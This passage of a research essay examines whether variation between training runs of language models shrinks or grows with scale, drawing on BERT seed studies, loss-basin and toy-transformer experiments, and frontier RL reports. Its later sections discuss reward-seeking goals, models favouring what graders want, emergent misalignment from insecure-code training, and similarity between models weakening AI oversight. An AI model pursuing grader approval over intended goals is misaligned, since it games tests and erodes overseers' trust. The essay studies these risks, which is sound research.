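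The predicted effect is small between most of the models compared so far. BERT-base is 768 units wide and BERT-large is 1,024, so BERT-large's spread should be √(768/1,024) = 0.87 times BERT-base's. No experiment with ten seeds could detect a difference that small, so the lack of a measurable fall on HANS doesn't count against the argument. BERT-large also has twice as many layers, and the argument doesn't cover depth.

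The argument has held up well in some realistic settings. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and language models of many widths and compared their outputs on individual test examples. On an easy set of five million small images, networks only 128 units wide behaved much like far wider ones throughout training. On ImageNet, this took a width of about 512, and on Wikipedia text about 4,000. Variation due to the starting weights fell in inverse proportion to width.

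Several of the conditions behind these results don't hold in ordinary fine-tuning:

- Vyas and colleagues scaled the starting weights and learning rates with width by a particular method, μP, which keeps wide networks learning new internal features. They did not find the same consistency under the other scaling method they tested.
- Their main experiments used each example once, apart from four passes over ImageNet with altered images. Fine-tuning on MNLI usually repeats the same data three times. When Vyas and colleagues reused a small dataset many times, widening the networks no longer made their training errors converge. Test errors did converge, except when half the labels were wrong.
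- They held training time fixed. The differences between widths grew as training continued, especially on harder tasks, so a larger network trained for longer may be no closer to the limit.
- They tested on the same kind of data as they trained on, not on a diagnostic set.

A further problem is that the argument is about random starting weights throughout the network, while fine-tuned copies of BERT share all their starting weights except those of the small new layer. They differ most in the order of their training data. Every unit in a network is trained on the same batches, so averaging over more units can't remove the effect of their order. Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths, trained on the same batches, had the same small ups and downs in loss early in training. A very wide network could still give different results with different data orders.

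Data order can matter as much as the starting weights in pretraining too. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaging the predictions of several models helped whether the models differed only in starting weights or only in data order, and it helped slightly more when they differed in data order. Which factor matters more may depend on the setting. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes* (2022) studied small networks that learned polynomials, and traced most of the variance behind their extra error to the starting weights and little to the sample of training data.

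Width also changes the average result, and this effect can be larger than its effect on the variation between runs. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, which removes most of the random variation, and the average still did worse than a single wide network. At small widths, this shortfall was much larger than the error due to randomness. A wider network may therefore score higher mainly because the typical run is better.

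### Separate valleys in the loss surface

The averaging argument assumes that runs are small deviations from one typical solution, but the loss surface may have several valleys, or basins. Juneja and colleagues' two clusters among the 100 copies of BERT are the best evidence for this. They defined the barrier between two runs with weights θ₁ and θ₂ as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

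L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

where L is the loss on MNLI. This is how far the loss on the straight line between the runs rises above a smooth blend of their own losses. To find the clusters, they took the largest barrier on any part of the line, which also detects a hill that the two endpoints alone would hide.

The 12 models in the smaller cluster behaved as if they ignored word order, and all of them scored below about 16% on the lexical-overlap pairs where that shortcut fails. The models in the larger cluster seemed more sensitive to sentence structure, but this came with a different shortcut, as they were more likely to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause within it. So neither valley corresponds to full understanding of the sentences.

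Juneja and colleagues found clusters on two other tasks. Among 100 copies of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions, the clusters differed only slightly on a diagnostic set, with average F1 scores of 43.6% and 42.4%. Among 48 copies trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one model stood apart from the rest and did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

They also followed the duplicate-question models during training. Some models near the border of the weaker cluster moved to the stronger one, but models deep inside either cluster moved further in. Longer training would not have changed the outcome for the models deep inside a cluster, and an early measurement could have predicted it.

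Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) later located the difference inside the network, in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. From the 100 models, they took the ten that did best on the lexical-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. They joined the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. This technique, called stitching, works only if the later layers can use the early layers' output.

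Almost any two models could exchange their early layers without losing accuracy. Joining a good model to a bad one after about three quarters of the layers reduced accuracy considerably, while joining two good or two bad models there barely reduced it. The groups therefore differ mainly in about the last three of BERT's twelve layers. All the copies seem to build similar representations and then use them differently, which fits the finding that BERT contains information about sentence structure that it doesn't always use. Brown and colleagues chose models from the extremes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the other 80 models fall into two groups or lie in between.

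Pretraining could reduce the spread by placing the starting point well inside one valley, so that changes in data order can't push a run into another. The lack of clear clusters among RoBERTa models is consistent with this, as is an experiment in which Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer alone before they fine-tuned the whole model. Training that layer is a problem with a single valley, so all runs began full fine-tuning from similar points. The barriers became much lower and the two clusters were no longer distinct. But the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly, so most of the spread must have another source.

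None of these experiments varied model size. A larger model could have fewer separate valleys, but it could also have a new one if it can represent a solution that the smaller model can't.

### Why a larger model can vary more

If a model is too small to learn the intended rule, every run fails and the seed hardly matters. A larger model may be able to learn either the rule or a shortcut, and the seed can then determine which one it learns. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on short problems and evaluating them on longer ones.

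In their counting task, a model receives two numbers and lists every number from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 and tested on 60. In the addition task, they trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on 40. They varied the models' depth and width separately and trained hundreds of models at each size.

| Task | Seeds per size | Depths tested | Widths tested |
|---|---|---|---|
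| Counting | 250 | 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers (width 512) | 64 to 1,024 (4 layers) |
| Addition | 200 | 1 to 12 layers (width 512) | 64 to 768 (6 layers) |

The counting results at different depths are the clearest example of a spread that rises and then falls. With one layer, every run failed on the longer sequences, despite nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths. With two layers, 25% of the 250 runs failed (95% interval about 20% to 31%). At the greatest depth, that group of failures was gone. If successful runs scored 100% and failed ones 0%, the standard deviation would have gone from 0 to 43 points and back to about 0.

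On addition, the smallest models also failed in every run. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at a width of 128 when Zhao and colleagues varied width. The share of successful runs then grew gradually with size, but some runs failed even in the largest models tested. The failed runs might disappear in larger models, as they did on the counting task, but the experiment doesn't show at what size.

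On the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the mean fell because more runs failed. The argument that random differences average out can't explain the extra failures, because it applies only if runs cluster around a single solution.

These models had no pretraining, and the seed set all their starting weights, so the sizes at which they changed are weak evidence of when fine-tuned models would change. But Zhao and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they trained copies of the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B on mixes with different shares of multiple-choice questions. At a 5% share, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around chance or higher.

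Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also split into groups, but the larger size moved the transition range to a smaller share of questions in the mix. At 10%, where the smaller model's runs were most divided, the larger model's runs were already past this range. Whether a larger model appears more consistent can therefore depend on how much relevant data the experiment uses.

If the same process explains why the larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet varied more on negation, then adding training data on negation should reduce the spread between runs in the large models first.

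### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms favour different hypotheses about the spread, and they also predict different patterns in the individual scores.

| Mechanism | Hypothesis it favours | Pattern in the individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| The intended feature becomes easier to use than the shortcut | The spread rises, then falls | Runs shift from the shortcut to the intended rule, with most variation when the two are equally easy |
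| The representation needs less change | The spread rises, then falls | Copies of weak and strong models are consistent, and copies of borderline models are not |
| Random differences average out in wide networks | The spread shrinks | A single cluster that narrows as 1/√N |
| The loss surface has separate valleys | The spread shrinks if pretraining leads every run to one valley, but rises if a new valley comes within reach | Clusters merge or appear |
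| Narrow networks have a worse typical run | Mainly the mean rises | A single cluster that moves up more than it narrows |

The hypothesis that only the mean rises has the least support from theory, because none of these mechanisms implies that relative spread stays constant in general. Relative spread was nearly constant for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on HANS, but this may be because changes cancelled out across sentence types or were too small to detect with ten seeds.

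BERT-base and RoBERTa-base are both 768 units wide, so width can't explain why RoBERTa's runs were much more alike on conjunctions and relative clauses but differed more on passives. Changes in how easily fine-tuning can use grammatical features could explain both results, if pretraining had made the intended rule clearly easier to use than the shortcut for relative clauses but only about as easy for passives. Measuring the relative extractability of these features in both models would test this.

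## What does the trend predict for frontier-scale systems?

A frontier system (one of the most capable models of its time) can nearly perfect one skill while only partly learning another. Its training may also leave some questions open, such as which goal it should learn when several fit its rewards. The three hypotheses about the spread make different predictions for each of these cases.

| Hypothesis | Skills near the ceiling | Skills in the transition range | Choices the training data leave open |
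|---|---|---|---|
| The spread shrinks | Runs score even more alike than the high mean requires | Runs score alike even at a mean of 50% | Runs increasingly make the same choice |
| Only the mean rises | Runs score alike because they have little room to differ | Runs differ as much as smaller models did at the same mean | No prediction, since neither choice counts as a higher score |
| The spread rises, then falls | Runs score alike, apart from rare failures | Runs differ most | Runs agree if one choice is much easier to learn, and split if two are about equally easy |

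### Skills with a right answer

All three hypotheses predict a small spread near the ceiling, so results there can't distinguish between them. Small differences in single-step accuracy between runs can still matter, because frontier systems often work through long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, a copy that gets 99.5% of steps right will finish 61% of tasks, while one that gets 99% right will finish 37%.

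The seed should matter most for skills in the transition range, and larger models will keep bringing new skills into that range. A developer that trains only one model of each size may therefore misread its results. Zhao and colleagues plotted performance against size for small models trained from scratch, keeping the seed the same across sizes. With some seeds the skill appeared suddenly at a certain size, and with others it improved smoothly. A sudden jump can therefore occur just because the larger model happened to land in the successful group.

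### Choices that reward doesn't settle

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, a model whose goal is to write correct code and one whose goal is to pass tests may earn the same reward throughout training. They would behave differently only later, for example when the tests are faulty.

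A simple model of selection shows what more training would do. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, such as pursuing a particular goal. On average, one training step changes p by

η · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where η depends on the size of the step. If the trait earns more reward, it spreads in every run, so longer training makes the runs agree. If it earns the same reward, the term in brackets is zero. The outcome then depends on how common the trait was at the start and on which attempts the model happens to sample. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same division between selection during training and the likelihood of each motivation beforehand.

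Luck can add up over a long run. Population genetics offers a rough comparison. If every step reset p to the share seen in N random attempts, the relative spread between runs after t steps would be

√(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ)

For large N, this is 0.31 when t is a tenth of N and 0.80 when t equals N. Real training changes a model much less at each step, and many methods penalise it for moving far from its starting point, so the drift should be slower. But more steps should still increase the drift, and larger batches should reduce it. Frontier training has both, so this argument doesn't settle whether scale increases or reduces the drift.

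One reason to expect agreement is that all runs start from the same model, which may already favour one option. *What am I, if not an AI?* used reinforcement learning to stop two chat models from identifying as AI, without rewarding any particular replacement identity. The training used about 200 prompts about identity, and another model scored the answers. In most runs, Mistral 7B identified as a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B's personas varied more, though most were working-class people from rural America. These personas probably came from the starting models. The two models are about the same size, so the difference in consistency suggests that agreement depends on what a model learned before fine-tuning, not just on its size.

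Scale should also make finding rare strategies depend less on luck. If a strategy turns up once in a million attempts, a run of a million attempts has a 37% chance of never producing it, so only some runs could reinforce it. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Reflection AI used over 100 million attempts to train its model Beam. At that scale, every run would almost certainly produce the strategy, about 100 times on average.

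More varied training may partly determine which strategies prevail. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across environments (task settings in which a model acts and receives a score). For example, if 1,000 successful attempts are spread evenly across 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced about 10 times, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

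*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of its initial frequency against training variety.

These predictions concern which trait becomes more common, not whether runs agree. Runs would agree if selection for reward-seeking were strong in all of them. Close to the boundary, small random differences could leave some runs on each side. Varied training may also leave more than one general strategy viable. Doing what the user intended and seeking reward both work in many environments, and if they earn the same reward, adding more environments won't favour either one.

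Evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The two models differ in far more than their seed, so we can't infer from these results whether a second run of o3 would have turned out like the first.

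Training runs can end up very different from one another when the reward has no fixed criteria. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. All runs saw the same prompts in the same order, but half used one wording of the request for a reward and half used another.

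Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, copies identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Some claimed human-like feelings, some praised the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and notes that many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question. A 2-billion-parameter model that grades itself is also far less constrained than a frontier model whose programs must pass tests. The experiment is good evidence that identical prompts and starting weights don't guarantee the same persona, but weak evidence about how often frontier runs would produce different ones.

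Larger models may also have more possible ways to generalise. A small model might be unable to represent a goal such as "do whatever the grader rewards", while a larger one could learn either that goal or the intended one. For the same reason, a larger model can vary more across seeds on a grammatical rule.

Scale probably makes runs agree when reward favours one goal or pretraining already makes one much more likely. There is little reason to expect agreement otherwise. As runs improve at a skill, they eventually all approach the maximum score, but when two goals earn equal reward, improvement doesn't favour either one. Runs that do agree may also agree on the wrong goal, as some large models did when they became broadly harmful after training on insecure code.

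### Why similar errors in different models don't settle the question

Models from different companies seem to be making more of the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured similarity with a version of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Diender used for RoBERTa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. On questions with ten options, chance agreement is about 28% for two models that are 50% accurate and 81% for two that are 90% accurate.

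Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. They see this as a risk when developers use one model to check another, because the checker may miss errors that it also makes. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

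The comparison used models from different developers, not repeated runs of one recipe, so none of this is direct evidence about seeds. Developers may be training on more of the same text or using more similar methods, which could make their models more alike without changing how much one developer's runs differ. Among BERT models, the trend across seeds went the other way, with runs of the larger sizes sharing a smaller proportion of their mistakes.

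Similarity between developers' models sets a lower limit on agreement between seeds. Averaged over two recipes, two runs of the same recipe must agree at least as often as a run of one recipe agrees with a run of the other. (If a and b are the probabilities that the two recipes produce a given answer, this follows from ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2.) This limit rises as developers' models become more alike, but agreement between seeds could still fall if it is now well above the limit.

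### From small classifiers to long reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments with dozens of seeds used supervised classifiers with fewer than a billion parameters. BERT-large is about thirty times the size of BERT-mini. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as BERT-large. Extending the trend that far means assuming that nothing important changes over a much larger range than anyone measured.

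Frontier training has also shifted towards reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) as pretraining, according to Lambert. The figure was more than 170% for Beam in October 2026 and about 400% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in November. GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of the time goes into generating attempts. Even so, a short supervised fine-tuning run is no longer a good model of how frontier systems acquire their behaviour.

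In supervised fine-tuning, two seeds usually give a model the same examples in different orders. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become its training data, so runs that diverge early then learn from different data. An approach that becomes slightly more common by luck will receive more reinforcement. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple model to illustrate such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how they depend on the starting model.

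Some developers also train several specialist models and then train a final model to imitate them all, as Lambert describes. Chance in many training runs then affects the final model. Combining the specialists might average out some of their differences, but it could also pass on an odd behaviour from one of them.

Repeated reinforcement-learning runs often give similar task scores. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine-learning work three times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, varying the task order and the sampling of attempts. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.0 point on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points over three seeds for an 8-billion-parameter research agent. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), scores from three near-identical training runs of another 8-billion-parameter agent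 varied only slightly more than scores from repeated tests of a single trained copy.

One comparison of two model sizes suggests that scores vary less across seeds in the larger model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs, with three seeds in each of three settings. The standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. Even with the three settings combined, the difference would be significant only if one size's standard deviation were about 2.4 times the other's. The evidence is borderline because these figures imply a ratio of roughly 2 to 3.

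Other training setups vary much more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs and worked out how many seeds a developer needs to confirm an improvement. Its figures match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level:

seeds per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / improvement)²

By this calculation, confirming an improvement of 5 points would take 16 seeds, 3 points would take 44, and 2 points would take 99. With a standard deviation of 1 point, as in *MLToolBench*, 4 seeds would be enough to confirm a 2-point improvement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed affected their Greek model's accuracy more than any change they made to its data or training recipe.

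All these studies scored models on tasks with right answers. Stable scores on such tasks are weak evidence that the copies also learned the same goal. *Value dynamics* notes that few studies track a model's values through training across seeds.

### What a developer can learn from a few runs

Suppose a share q of all possible runs would behave badly. The chance that n independent runs all behave well is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on q:

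q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs, all well behaved | Upper limit on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After one good run, the recipe could still produce bad runs at almost any rate, however many questions the developer asks that copy. This matters when the developer retrains the model or treats tests of one version as evidence about the next. It doesn't matter if the developer releases the exact copy it tested, because no one uses the other copies. The limit also assumes that the tests would reveal a bad run. If two goals produce the same behaviour on every test, the developer can't distinguish them even after 300 passes.

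Google researchers have published repeated runs for BERT and for T5 reward models, but the largest model had 3 billion parameters. Repeating all of a frontier model's reinforcement learning would be very expensive. Inkling 2 Small's took an estimated 0.44 million GPU-hours, so 50 runs would take 22 million, about 200 times the estimate for its pretraining.

Developers could use less compute by saving the model partway through training and repeating only the last stage. Because the copies share all earlier training, differences between them would give a rough minimum for how much complete runs differ. Developers could also make many short runs and look for early signs of where each is heading. In the experiments behind *value dynamics*, a judge chose between a model's candidate answers. How widely the answers differed in the first round, and how closely the judge's preferences tracked a given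 value, predicted where that value ended up. But short runs could miss late changes. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, some copies became misaligned only in the last third of training.

### A decisive experiment

To separate the hypotheses, researchers would need one model family at four or more sizes, for example 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, with the same design and pretraining text. They should save each model at several points during pretraining, so they can vary the amount of pretraining without changing size. They should also pretrain at least the smaller models several times with different seeds, since a single run might turn out unusually good or bad.

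They would then fine-tune every saved model with 50 seeds on identical data. If scores are roughly normal, 50 seeds per model would be enough to detect a one-third fall in standard deviation about 80% of the time. Four sizes and three amounts of pretraining would take 600 runs. Another 600 runs with reinforcement learning on the same tasks would show whether the results from supervised fine-tuning also hold for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning method should be the same at every size, because using LoRA only for the largest models would make its effect hard to separate from that of size. It would also help to compare runs after equal numbers of steps and at equal training loss, since larger models learn in fewer steps.

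The choice of tests matters as much as the number of runs. A small pilot could find diagnostic sets of varying difficulty, so that every model averages between about 20% and 80% on some of them. At least one further test should offer two goals that earn exactly the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. For every test, the researchers should publish the error rate, each run's score and its answers to individual examples.

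Relative spread would then distinguish a shrinking spread from a rising mean. If the spread instead rises and then falls, it should peak at a different point on each test, with harder tests peaking at larger model sizes or later in pretraining. On the test with two equally rewarded goals, the researchers would check whether the share of runs choosing each goal moves towards 0% or 100% as models grow.

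Before training the largest model, they should also predict its results from those of the three smaller ones. If the prediction fails over a fourfold increase in size within one family, there would be little basis for extending the trend to a model more than ten times the size of the largest one.
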